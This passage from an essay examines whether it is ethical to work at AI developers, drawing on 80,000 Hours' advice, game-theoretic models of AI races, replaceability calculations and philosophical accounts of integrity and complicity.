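80,000 Hours advises people not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good. One reason is that people may misjudge the consequences. Someone comparing many jobs will tend to pick one whose benefits they have overestimated, and is especially likely to fool themselves if they also stand to gain money or status. 80,000 Hours also gives weight to the possibility that consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter, is wrong. It cites a survey of 931 professional philosophers in which only 23.6 percent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

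For people who aren't sure, it suggests some rough tests. If the benefits are about 100 times as large as the harms, most people would accept the harms, though the number might be 10 for someone close to consequentialism and more than 1,000 for someone who takes constraints very seriously. Below that level, a person should ask:

- whether they would use the harm as a means to the good result, or merely cause it as a side effect;
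- whether the people who end up worse off have consented;
- whether anyone is exploited or treated unjustly.

When the harm is only a side effect, 80,000 Hours thinks benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough to justify taking the job. It admits that philosophers dispute all of these tests, and the numbers are its impression of what people think. Using them also requires knowing the size of the benefits and harms.

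The tests are easier to apply in industries where somebody has estimated the harm. 80,000 Hours considers a person who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 to effective charities, which it estimates would save about seven lives a year. By rough estimates, an average finance job does $42,000 to $70,000 of damage a year, and the donations do more than 50 times as much good. Experts disagree about whether the effect of a job at an AI developer is good or bad, so a ratio of 50 or 100 would be largely a guess.

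The hypothetical security engineer removes five times as much risk as she adds. She adds risk only as a side effect of protecting the models, so that ratio may be enough to justify joining. But the people she puts at risk haven't consented, which counts against joining. Whether their lack of consent should decide the matter depends on what makes it wrong to impose a risk on someone.

### Imposing a risk on people who have not consented

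A man may swallow an experimental pill that has a 1 in 50 chance of killing him, but he may not slip the same pill into his neighbour's coffee, even if it is just as likely to do the neighbour good. *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, makes no moral distinction between the two cases. Most people think the difference is enormous. If Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is even roughly right, AI developers are treating 8 billion people much more like the drugged neighbour than like the man who chose to take the pill.

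Nobody can ask for consent to every risk, however. A woman who drives to the shops slightly endangers every pedestrian she passes, but she doesn't violate their rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this as a problem for theories based on rights, because it is hard to say how low the probability of harm must be for imposing a risk to be acceptable.

*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) separates two ideas of risk, one based on how probable a harm is and the other on how normal it would be. Roughly, if a careful driver with good brakes hits someone, something unusual must have happened, such as a child running out from behind a van. If the driver's brakes have failed, a collision needs no such explanation. This could matter for AI because people who disagree about the probability of disaster can still agree that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.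 If a company built one anyway and it harmed people, that would look more like the collision with failed brakes, even to someone who had thought the chance was 1 percent.

A remaining question is who could consent on everyone's behalf. Carlsmith thinks that private companies should never have the power to gamble with everyone's lives. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 open letter, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and there is "strong public buy-in". Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Carlsmith said at the time that he had not signed it, mainly because he wanted to work out what kind of public support it makes sense to require before allowing an otherwise safe technology.

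Carlsmith's position may seem inconsistent, since he thinks no company should impose the risk but supports helping one that does. The best answer is that the surgeon's victim loses everything and gets nothing in return, while the security engineer makes every person on Earth slightly less likely to die. Anyone who understood what she was doing would therefore have a reason to agree to it.

This answer defends the engineer better than it defends her employer. If everyone is safer because she works there, nobody has much of a complaint against her, but they could still complain that the company has no right to build the technology that makes her work necessary. An engineer whose work makes the models more dangerous can't use this defence unless he can show that other people would be building something worse.

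### If others will build it anyway

Developers who take the danger of superintelligence seriously usually justify trying to build it by saying that somebody else would build it anyway. Carlsmith thinks only this kind of justification could work, given how little anyone knows about building superintelligence safely. He also warns that it is easy to abuse, for instance by someone who mainly wants to be involved.

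An excuse that every competitor can use is suspicious. If each developer races only because the others are racing, they may all be taking a risk that none of them wants. Game theorists call one version of this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, developers A and B each decide whether to pause or race. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

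| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (6 rather than 5) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had paused.

Some people conclude that a responsible developer should pause, because that is the policy it would want every developer to follow. Carlsmith replies that some companies in the race, and some that might join it, apparently intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does. If one company is certain to race, another can't bring about a pause by both and can only choose between pausing alone and racing too.

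This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic should shut down on its own, but a poor reason to refuse to negotiate, because a developer can offer to pause on condition that its rivals do too. Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic should be ready to join such an effort. How far his reply applies also depends on which developers are committed to racing. The three that backed Amodei's call for a slower pace may not be among them, although none has shown that it would keep to an agreement.

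People also cite China as a rival that would never stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes that a race between countries is inevitable, and argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. A government could race without announcing it, but anyone who relies on the claim that China will build superintelligence regardless should have evidence that it is trying to.

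The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is dangerous even for the country that wins, since it could lose control of what it builds. In the paper's table, two countries get 5 each if both refrain from racing, but if only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

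Applying this to the two developers means changing one number in the table, so that racing alone is worth 3 instead of 6. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pause. Then A can expect:

- 5*q* from pausing;
- 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = *q* + 2 from racing.

Pausing is better for A when 5*q* is greater than *q* + 2, which is when *q* is above one half and B is more likely than not to keep its word. In the original dilemma, A would not have paused however much it trusted B.

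The level of danger in a race can also determine whether the developers face a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development earns more points in every round, but players who choose it build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of not losing everything. Both therefore do better by being unsafe if the total risk is below about 13 percent (9 divided by 68), and worse if it is above that. Two developers in the same race could disagree about whether there is a dilemma because one puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent.

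An individual employee isn't a player in these games, since the company won't pause just because she leaves. But the games do suggest jobs worth looking for. If developers are in a stag hunt, someone who invents a reliable way to check that a rival has paused could raise *q* enough for both to stop. That work might be worth doing even at a company that is currently making things worse. An engineer who helps the company race faster can't defend his job by pointing out that a pause would be better for everyone.

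### How many people meet the conditions

In *Debate*, a 2024 post on the web forum LessWrong, Ben and Lawrence argued over whether it is ethical to work at an AI capabilities company. They assigned the sides at random and spent about an hour and three-quarters looking for the strongest arguments, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion. Both assumed that these companies risk causing human extinction or permanent takeover by AI.

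Ben, who had to defend joining, offered four grounds for it:

1. The person has a concrete plan for preventing the catastrophe. Ben thought that a 10 percent chance of success would be enough.
2. The person can limit the damage from inside, or resign publicly when something goes badly wrong. Ben mentioned Daniel Kokotajlo, whose resignation from OpenAI proved very influential.
3. The person is senior enough to tell the public how dangerous the technology is, and to ask governments to stop it.
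4. The situation is so bad that it is better for some opponents of extinction to hold power in the company than for none to, even if they can't yet see how to use it.

Ben was reluctant to endorse the last of these, and suspected that people should not use it when the risk is extinction. Lawrence accepted that someone could in principle be right to join, but argued that almost nobody is in the positions Ben described. He guessed that fewer than 10 of the thousands who had joined a developer citing safety concerns were in such a position. He said the money and status are so attractive that people should distrust anyone who claims to be joining for ethical reasons. He would make an exception for researchers who can't do their work without a developer's models or computers, but only if the company leaves them free to do it and they can resist the influence of money and their colleagues' opinions.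 He thought hardly anyone met all these conditions.

Lawrence guessed his number while arguing an assigned side, so it isn't much evidence. His claim that nobody had ever led a large AI company while loudly warning the public about it also looks weaker now. He said a company whose leaders talked like that could not reach a value of $10 billion, but Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic is worth far more than that. However, Amodei hasn't asked anyone to shut his company down, which is what Ben had in mind.

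Lawrence's warning about motives is harder to dismiss. Many people will find it easy to believe they have a plan to prevent catastrophe if the belief comes with a very high salary. As a safeguard, Ben suggested that before joining, a person could publish a list of things that would make them leave and appoint three trusted friends to question them every quarter. They would have to quit if two of the three told them to. Lawrence doubted that people would agree to this or that companies would hire them if they did. Ben thought nobody could ethically work for a company that refused to hire someone for this reason.

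Ben also saw a danger in his own argument. If everyone who opposes a project joins it to be a good influence, they may end up doing much of its work. He asked readers to imagine that half of all Nazis had privately opposed Nazism but stayed because they thought it better to have some opposition inside. He thought this would clearly have been a mistake, and suggested that people who oppose an organisation should supply less than 5 percent of its resources. At Anthropic in September 2026, 5 percent of the staff would have been 265 people.

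Applicants can't easily follow this rule, because they don't know how many of their colleagues secretly agree with them. Five hundred people could each conclude that they were a useful exception and together keep a harmful project going. The danger is greatest when opponents take ordinary engineering jobs. Ben would presumably worry less about a company where half the staff opposed the project if those opponents spent their time looking for dangerous flaws rather than training the models.

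A commenter objected that both debaters had overlooked the risk that a less careful company might take the lead if careful people refused to help the most careful one. The commenter compared this to the situation of the scientists who helped the United States build an atomic bomb because they feared the Nazis would build one first. Ben answered that hardly any of those scientists thought the bomb might kill everyone. He would accept a rule that let people help their country race to build a terrible weapon, but not a weapon they expected to ignite the atmosphere. He thought nobody should use safety as a reason to join a project like that unless they had a definite plan for preventing the disaster.

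Ben and Lawrence also disagreed about what people at the companies would otherwise do. Lawrence thought that almost all of them had better options, such as policy work or independent research, and that organisations like METR struggled to hire because they couldn't match the companies' pay. Ben guessed that the developers employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and that there weren't enough independent organisations to take them. He thought most of them would go to a big technology company or a trading firm and earn somewhat less.

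## How much difference one employee makes

An engineer who trains models at an AI developer might say that she does almost no harm, because the company has a long list of applicants and would have somebody else at her desk within weeks. This is an argument from replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. To check it, she has to compare what happens if she takes the job with what happens if she turns it down:

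effect of taking the job = Y − pR + pD − A

- Y is the effect she has in the job.
- R is the effect the runner-up would have had in it.
- p is the chance that the company would have filled the post without her.
- D is the good the runner-up does elsewhere if she gets the job.
- A is the good she would have done elsewhere.

The chance p applies to both R and D because, if the company would have left the post empty without her, the runner-up would be working elsewhere whatever she decided.

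Suppose that the engineer would do 10 units of harm in a capabilities job and the runner-up would do 9. There is an 80 percent chance that the company would have hired the runner-up, who will otherwise do 1 unit of good somewhere else. The engineer could do 3 units of good in another job. With these invented numbers, the effect of taking the job is:

−10 − 0.8 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1 − 3 = −5.0

Now take a safety researcher who would do 6 units of good, and whose runner-up would do 4. If everything else is the same, the effect is:

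6 − 0.8 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 − 3 = 0.6

Because employees are replaceable, a capabilities engineer does less harm than her work suggests, and a safety researcher does much less good than his does. Anyone who uses replaceability to excuse capabilities work has to apply the same discount to safety work.

Even if the company is certain to hire someone else who would do the same 10 units of harm, the engineer's total is −10 + 10 + 1 − 3 = −2, not zero. The harm cancels out, but she has given up 3 units of good, while the runner-up she freed does only 1.

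The next table changes only the chance that the company would have filled the post.

| Chance of filling the post without you | Capabilities post | Safety post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 | +3 |
| 0.5 | −8 | +1.5 |
| 0.8 | −5 | +0.6 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 |

An applicant rarely knows this chance, but here it doesn't change the decision, because the capabilities job is harmful in every row and the safety job is never worse than neutral. What the applicant would do instead can matter more. If the safety researcher could do 4 units of good elsewhere instead of 3, his total would fall from 0.6 to −0.4. So whether many safety staff should work at a developer could depend on what they would otherwise be doing, which Ben and Lawrence disagree about.

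Not all the good the runner-up does in their next job is additional, because someone else might have filled that job too. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that comparing yourself with a single replacement is too simple, since each decision sets off a chain of replacements. Suppose the runner-up goes to a university and does 3 units of good there, but there was an 80 percent chance that the university would otherwise have hired a third person, who would have done 2.5. The runner-up's move then adds 3 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 1 unit, if we ignore what the third person does next. The engineer should value her own alternative in the same way, counting only the good that nobody else would have done in that job.

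The runner-up could also join a rival developer. If they do 8 units of harm there, taking the capabilities job has an effect of −12.2 instead of −5. This is plausible when several developers are competing for the same people, so anyone who argues that somebody else would do the job should also ask what that person will do if they don't get it.

### MacAskill's defence of controversial careers

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) uses replaceability to defend taking a morally controversial job in order to give the money away. He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone who saved nine, she saves only one more life a week by working there. But if she takes a lucrative job and donates two-thirds of her salary, she does good that her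 replacement almost certainly would not have done, since hardly anyone gives away that much.

MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by earning money to donate as by working for a charity. Her donations might pay for two workers at charities ten times as effective as the one she would have joined, and half the good she would have done there would have happened without her (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40).

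MacAskill then asks whether Sophie may earn money to donate by working for a company that does harm. His main example is a petrochemical company that speeds up climate change. The damage depends on total carbon dioxide emissions, so if Sophie causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, she makes nobody worse off, and her donations help some people. He concludes that the world's poorest people, if they understood the situation, would all ask her to take the job.

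A trader who speculates on wheat is a harder case, because she makes different trades than her replacement would and so harms different people. MacAskill thinks the job can still be the better choice if she avoids the most damaging trades, or if her donations do much more good than her trading does harm. It matters to him that the harm is an unintended side effect. He does not extend the argument to hit men or concentration camp guards.

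The extinction risk from an AI developer is more like the harm from carbon dioxide than the harm from wheat speculation, because it falls on everyone. The argument might therefore cover an engineer who gives away most of her salary and does no more harm than the runner-up for her job would have done, but not one who keeps the money.

The condition about the runner-up is also hard to meet. MacAskill assumes that a charity with good selection criteria will pick Sophie because she is slightly better at saving lives than the next candidate, but he sees no reason to think she would cause more emissions than her replacement at the petrochemical company. This may be fair for a petrochemical engineer, who could be good at her job because she designs cleaner plants. But a good pretraining researcher makes models more capable sooner, which is harmful in the eyes of someone who thinks faster progress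 is dangerous. On that view, if the developer chooses its staff as well as the charity does, the researcher it hires will do more harm than the runner-up would have.

Her donations could make up for this in the calculation if they did more than 5 units of good, but they would have to continue for years. MacAskill accepts that people in lucrative careers may burn out, or may come to share their colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggests making a public promise to donate, or even signing a legally binding deed.

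### Why companies can't replace people so easily

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology for the charity's early advice. 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. The charity worried that it had also put people off good jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

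Replaceability shows only that an employee's true impact is smaller than it looks, and people tend to forget to ask how much smaller. If an employee appears to do a great deal of harm, and their true impact is half of that, they still do a great deal of harm. Employers often say they find it hard to hire, which suggests that they sometimes leave posts empty or that the best candidate is much better than the next.

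In its advice on AI developers, 80,000 Hours argues that a job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next person, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. It also thinks that the high salaries and fast hiring at these companies show that they are short of talent. A fast-growing company might hire both the applicant and the runner-up. In that case the applicant displaces nobody, and the capabilities engineer is in the top row of the table, with a total of −13.

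Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in less than two years, so it probably does hire both in many cases. But a developer can also be short of computing power. One more engineer might then mainly take machine time from her colleagues, and her effect would be smaller than her salary suggests. AI's growing role in research could raise or lower the estimate. An engineer who directs a hundred AI agents may be harder to do without, or the agents may cover for her when she leaves.

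80,000 Hours also says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be worth considering. That seems too strong, because ignoring it means assuming that the company would have left the post empty. An applicant can try several values for replaceability, as in the table, and see whether her decision changes. She can also ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours advised in 2015.

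Another argument for taking a capabilities job is that one more person hardly matters in such a large field. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021, so an extra researcher would enlarge the field by only one part in 6,000. The adviser thought what this person learned could later do far more for safety.

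Even a small share of an enormous harm can be large. If capabilities research raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and an equal share for each of 6,000 researchers would be more than 13,000. The average is a crude guide to what one extra person does, and someone at a leading developer may well contribute more than the average conference author. The case for taking the job therefore depends on the later safety work being very valuable and on the person actually moving to it. 80,000 Hours is wary of such reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical acts. It recommends looking hard for another way to gain the same skills, although it doesn't claim that the argument is always wrong.

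Some people think certain acts are wrong even if someone else would otherwise do exactly the same thing. 80,000 Hours points out that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim just before he does. Few jobs are comparable to murder, and nobody in this example benefits from the switch. Cases in which refusing a job would leave people worse off are harder to judge.

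### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case of this kind, which the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reproduces. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is putting a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with much greater zeal.

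Suppose George would do 4 units of harm and the other chemist would do 10. Assume also that the laboratory is certain to hire one of them, and that neither would do anything important elsewhere. If George takes the job, he reduces the total harm by 10 − 4 = 6 units, before we count the benefit to his family, so a utilitarian should tell him to take it.

Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, thinks this is the wrong answer. Some of a person's aims are commitments he has built his life around. Williams argues that it is absurd to expect George to drop a commitment like that just because someone else's plans have changed the result of the utilitarian calculation. If he did, his actions would follow from other people's aims instead of his own convictions. Williams calls the demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

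A utilitarian can reply that the calculation already includes George's unhappiness at giving up his principles, and that the harm he would prevent outweighs it. Williams accepts this sort of answer for ordinary preferences but not for commitments. He thinks if George treated his opposition to the weapons as one satisfaction to trade off against others, he would already have stopped taking it seriously.

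The people the weapons may kill could make a stronger reply. If the zealous chemist invents a deadlier gas and George could have prevented it, they have some reason to say that he cared more about his own principles than about their lives. Williams would answer that utilitarianism makes George too responsible for what the other chemist does. But he doesn't think integrity always comes first. In his other well-known case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would have died anyway, and Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it.

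MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George but thinks that most people choosing a career are in a different position. Many have no deep commitment against the industry they might join, and some young people haven't formed any yet. Others may be mistaken about what their commitments require. If a campaigner hates oil companies only because they damage the climate, and she could do more for the climate by working at one and donating her pay, her deeper commitment would be a reason to join. MacAskill also mentions Friedrich Engels, whom few people would accuse of lacking integrity even though he worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx's research.

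Judging a job by its effects works for people who are committed to a result. Samuel Marks says that he works at Anthropic to make the worst outcomes less likely, so his job expresses his commitment if he is right about its effects. This approach works less well for someone who has spent years arguing that nobody should build superintelligence and would be helping to build it if she took the job. She may be committed to taking no part in the work herself, in which case she is right that her commitment rules out the job.

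George's case also differs from most hiring at AI developers. He would do good in the laboratory only by being less productive than the other chemist, whereas a developer offers the job to the applicant it expects to be most productive. A capabilities engineer who planned to slow the company down would have to hide this from her employer, and she might not last long. Unless she plans to hold back, she can't claim both that she was the best applicant and that hiring her slows the work.

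### Who takes the jobs that others refuse

If people who share George's commitments turn down such jobs, people without those commitments will tend to get them. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested this in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. They began by asking people in Switzerland to rate how moral or immoral various industries are, and compared the ratings with wages in a national survey of workers, allowing for differences such as age, experience and industry size. Hourly pay was 7.4 to 14.8 percent higher in industries rated one standard deviation more immoral (a typical difference between industries), depending on which industries they included and whom they asked.

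Jobs in tobacco or weapons may have other drawbacks that push up pay, so the economists also ran two experiments. In the first, 240 participants played a game in which they could earn more by lying, at the expense of another person and of a donation to UNICEF for treating children with malaria. Just over a quarter lied for their own gain. The participants then competed for paid work over 15 rounds. The work was harmless for some groups, while others had to persuade a client to choose an option that earned the client nothing and cut one child's treatment from the donation.

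In the market for the harmful job, participants who lied offered to work 90.6 percent of the time and the others 61.6 percent. Almost everyone was willing to do the harmless job. The harmful work also paid roughly 1.5 to 3 Swiss francs more per round, and this pay gap did not close as participants gained experience.

In the first experiment, people who refused to work could reduce the harm, since some jobs might stay empty. The second experiment, with 354 participants, removed that possibility because a computer took any of the four jobs that people wouldn't do. Workers in the harmful job chose a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans, and moved money from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Each worker could move 0.60 francs, or give up 0.20 francs of their own pay to move only 0.40.

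The more honest participants applied for the job 79.4 percent of the time and the liars 96.8 percent, although someone who cared only about results would have wanted the job in order to move less money. The liars' employment rate was 21.5 percentage points higher, and the harmful work paid about half a franc more than harmless or charitable work. Many people evidently dislike doing such work themselves, even when refusing doesn't prevent the harm.

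This suggests that when a scrupulous person turns down a job that most people consider immoral, the runner-up is likely to be less scrupulous. In the experiment's harmful and charitable jobs combined, the more honest workers paid to do the better thing 40 percent of the time and the liars 16 percent. As a rough estimate from those rates, an honest worker in the harmful job would move 0.52 francs on average and a liar about 0.57, or 9 percent more.

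That difference is much too small to change the result for the capabilities engineer. With her other numbers unchanged, her taking the job would do good only if the runner-up would have done more than 15.25 units of harm, compared with her 10. But the experiment limited how much workers could differ, since the most careless could do only 50 percent more harm than the most careful. The gap might be much larger for a manager who decides whether a model is safe to release.

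Contrary to the economists' prediction, workers in the harmful job paid to do the better thing 17 percentage points more often than workers in the charitable job. Higher pay seems to explain part of this, and Schneider and colleagues cautiously suggest that some workers may have been trying to make up for what they were doing. A runner-up willing to take a harmful job may therefore behave better in it than her decision to apply for it would suggest.

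None of this research was about AI developers, and many people who apply to them think the work is good for the world. The results suggest that if people came to see AI companies as they see tobacco companies, the companies would have to pay more and would attract staff who care less about harm. Refusing to work for a developer could then raise its costs slightly, which the calculation for a single post leaves out, but it could also leave less scrupulous people in the jobs where judgement matters most.

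### Comparing roles

A cook at an AI developer makes almost no difference wherever she works, because the developer could easily find someone who cooks as well, and so could the hospital where she might otherwise work. Engineers and safety researchers have more influence on what the company builds, so the details of their jobs matter more.

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises against work that has speeding up AI as one of its main effects, though it allows exceptions. It suggests looking for jobs in these areas:

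- technical safety research, including work on alignment and on how models could cause harm;
- research and advocacy on how governments and companies should control AI;
- company policies for releasing models safely;
- security, especially protecting models from theft.

These posts can be very hard to fill because they need rare skills and a detailed understanding of the risks. Going by the table, a good candidate is therefore more valuable, since the company may not find anyone else. 80,000 Hours guesses that support jobs can help too, such as an operations job that improves coordination between the safety team and the rest of the company. It has a reservation about policy jobs, because policy staff have a conflict of interest when they help shape rules for their own employer and its competitors.

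People who accept all this can still disagree about safety research, because some of it also makes models more useful. The 6 units of good in the safety example might consist of 8 units from making models safer, minus 2 from speeding up their development. The runner-up's 4 units might be 6 minus the same 2. If we write *c* for the harm from speeding things up, the total effect of taking the job is:

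(8 − *c*) − 0.8 × (6 − *c*) + 0.8 × 1 − 3 = 1 − 0.2*c*

When *c* is 2, the total is 0.6, as before, and it becomes negative when *c* is above 5. The researcher is less responsible for the speed-up because the runner-up would probably have caused it too, but a critic who thinks *c* is 6 should still tell him to turn the job down.

Oliver Habryka, a critic of the leading developers, evidently thinks *c* is high for many jobs that companies call safety work. He was commenting on Eevee's *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), a forum post about effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can. Habryka wrote that a company can easily label a job "AI Safety" and then have the person work on something meant mainly to make money. His examples included setting up the systems that train models on human feedback, which he thought might help a bit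 with safety but would mainly bring billions of dollars to companies building larger models.

Earlier in the same discussion, Eevee argued that some useful work, such as promoting self-regulation in the industry, may be possible only inside a developer. They had also heard the argument that safety research sometimes needs more capable models. Safety researchers learned from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that they needed to work on aligning systems of that kind. But Eevee doubted that this was still a good reason to advance capabilities in 2023. It is probably a weaker reason now, since researchers can already study plenty of dangerous behaviour in today's models.

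Habryka's warning is a good reason to ignore job titles, but it doesn't show that most safety work is harmful. An applicant can ask what the company did with the team's last few results. If the company mostly used them to make the chatbot more pleasant to use, *c* is probably high. The invented safety researcher's results have twice delayed a release, so his *c* could be negative.

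## Complicity in what a company does

Suppose a manager at an AI developer decides to hide a failed safety test from the regulator and tells a clerk to delete the records. If the clerk refuses, a colleague will delete them instead. The clerk can't change what the regulator finds out, but if he deletes the records, most people would say he took part in the deception. Suppose also that a lorry breaks down that morning and delays an inspector who would otherwise have seen the records. Nobody would say the lorry driver took part, even though he made a difference to what the regulator found out.

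Complicity is therefore a different charge from making things worse, and it always involves someone else's wrong. Philosophers call the person who commits the wrong the principal (here, the manager) and the person complicit in it the accomplice. An engineer can be complicit in what her company does only if the company, or someone in charge of it, does something wrong. A company might do more harm than good without any such wrong, for example if it took every reasonable precaution and was unlucky.

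### Gardner on causing a wrong through someone else

In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argues that nobody can be an accomplice without contributing causally to the wrong. Principals, who commit the wrong, and accomplices both affect what happens, but accomplices do so through principals. If a woman pays a hitman to shoot her rival, she causes the death, but the hitman is the killer. Calling her the killer would leave out his responsibility for what he did.

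The clerk is an awkward case for this view, because the deception would have gone ahead without him. Gardner compares such people with an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. The dealer makes one sale and prevents a competitor's, but Gardner denies that the two cancel out, because the dealer has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't have to answer for other people's. He could use the competitor's sale to justify his own only if he sold the weapons in order to prevent it, and most arms dealers sell them to make money.

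An engineer who says that someone else would train the model has the same problem. Even if she is right, Gardner would let her rely on this only if she took the job to keep the other person out. A safety researcher who joined because he feared that a careless tester would get the post could rely on it. Consequentialists would object that the engineer's motives matter for judging her character but don't change whether she should have taken the job.

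Christopher Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that changing how a crime happens is not the same as contributing to it. If somebody gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of his green one, the shirt has nothing to do with the death. Kutz also describes a New Zealand case in which a man called Larkin overheard some men talking about robbing a liquor store and went to stand guard outside without telling them. The court found that he had arrived too late to be an accomplice. Kutz thinks Larkin would have been an accomplice if he had stood guard throughout the burglary, even if he had never needed to shout a warning and the burglary would have gone exactly the same way without him.

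Gardner can deny this. He thinks complicity requires actual help, and that a failed attempt to assist may be wrong without being complicity, just as attempted murder isn't murder. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (2008) he adds that accomplices contribute in several causally different ways. He can therefore count the clerk, who did delete the records, as an accomplice, but not the idle lookout. However, his view makes complicity depend heavily on luck. If two engineers each write code for a dangerous model and the company throws away one engineer's work, only the other is complicit in releasing it.

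### Kutz on joining in

Kutz thinks people who intentionally take part in what others do are accountable for it. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many airmen took part that no single airman affected the number of deaths, which *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* puts at 35,000 civilians. But each intended to do his part in the raid, so Kutz holds each accountable for the firestorm.

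*Complicitous Accountability* (2010) describes intentional participation as a threshold. Anyone who crosses it is accountable in some form, but this leaves open how severely others should judge them. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that nobody should accuse an individual airman of homicide, but that something would be wrong with an airman who didn't care about the dead because he hadn't changed how many died.

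Causation still matters to Kutz in deciding which kinds of act can count as complicity. Standing guard, unlike saying hello to burglars, is the kind of act that helps them. Someone who stands guard can be complicit even if he doesn't end up helping.

Kutz applies this to lawyers at the US Justice Department who, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, wrote memos arguing that the law permitted brutal interrogation methods. The government might well have used the methods without the memos, but Kutz holds the lawyers complicit because they endorsed the policy when the government asked for their view. A safety team is in a similar position if managers have already decided to release a model and only want the team's signature.

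Jensen (2020), discussing soldiers' liability in war, objects that Kutz's account largely fails to implicate people unless it relies on causation. Kutz's examples lend this some support, since all his accomplices did something that could have helped. But Kutz can answer that doing something that could have helped falls well short of actually helping, and few people would think the lawyers blameless if they learned that the interrogations would have happened anyway.

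The account may also let some people off too easily. A shopkeeper who sells bullets to a man he knows is about to commit a murder may care only about the sale, and so not be trying to take part in the killing. Criminal lawyers disagree about such people. Kutz notes that in Britain knowingly helping is generally enough for complicity, while the dominant American rule requires an intention to help. An engineer who doesn't care what her company does with its models, as long as it pays her, is rather like the shopkeeper.

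### Lepora and Goodin on degrees of complicity

English law lets a court punish an accomplice as if he had committed the crime himself. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, thinks the criminal law should abandon this kind of liability altogether. Chiara Lepora, who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin take a middle course. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. They hold that contributing knowingly to a wrong is enough to make someone complicit, and that wanting the wrong to succeed makes it worse. The blame that an act of complicity deserves, before anyone counts the good it does, depends on four factors:

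- Badness (BF) is how wrong the principal's act is.
- Responsibility (RF) depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, and whether he knew, or could and should have known, that he was contributing and that the principal's act was wrong.
- Contribution (CF) is how much the accomplice's act helps. It is larger if the help is essential, comes shortly before the wrong or can't be undone, and if the accomplice helped to make the plan.
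- Shared purpose (SP) is how far the accomplice wants what the principal wants.

Badness is a property of an act, not of the person who does it. If Sam forces Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife, Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam deserves more of the blame.

The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* puts the formula for an accomplice's blameworthiness (CB) in symbols:

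`CB = (RF*BF*CF) + (RF*SP)`

Suppose a developer wrongs everyone by building models that put them in serious danger without their consent. On a scale from 0 to 10, the badness is 8. The pretraining engineer and the safety researcher both work there freely and know what they are doing, so each has a responsibility of 1. The engineer's contribution is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researcher's is 0.05. She is keen for the company to succeed, which gives her a shared purpose of 6 out of 10, while he rejects its plan and scores 0. With these invented numbers, the results are:

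- engineer: (1 × 8 × 0.25) + (1 × 6) = 8
- safety researcher: (1 × 8 × 0.05) + (1 × 0) = 0.4

If the engineer kept working but stopped caring whether the company succeeded, her score would fall only to 2. If the researcher began to hope that his company would win the race, giving him a shared purpose score of 3, his total score would rise to 3.4. He would then be more to blame than the indifferent engineer, although she contributes five times as much.

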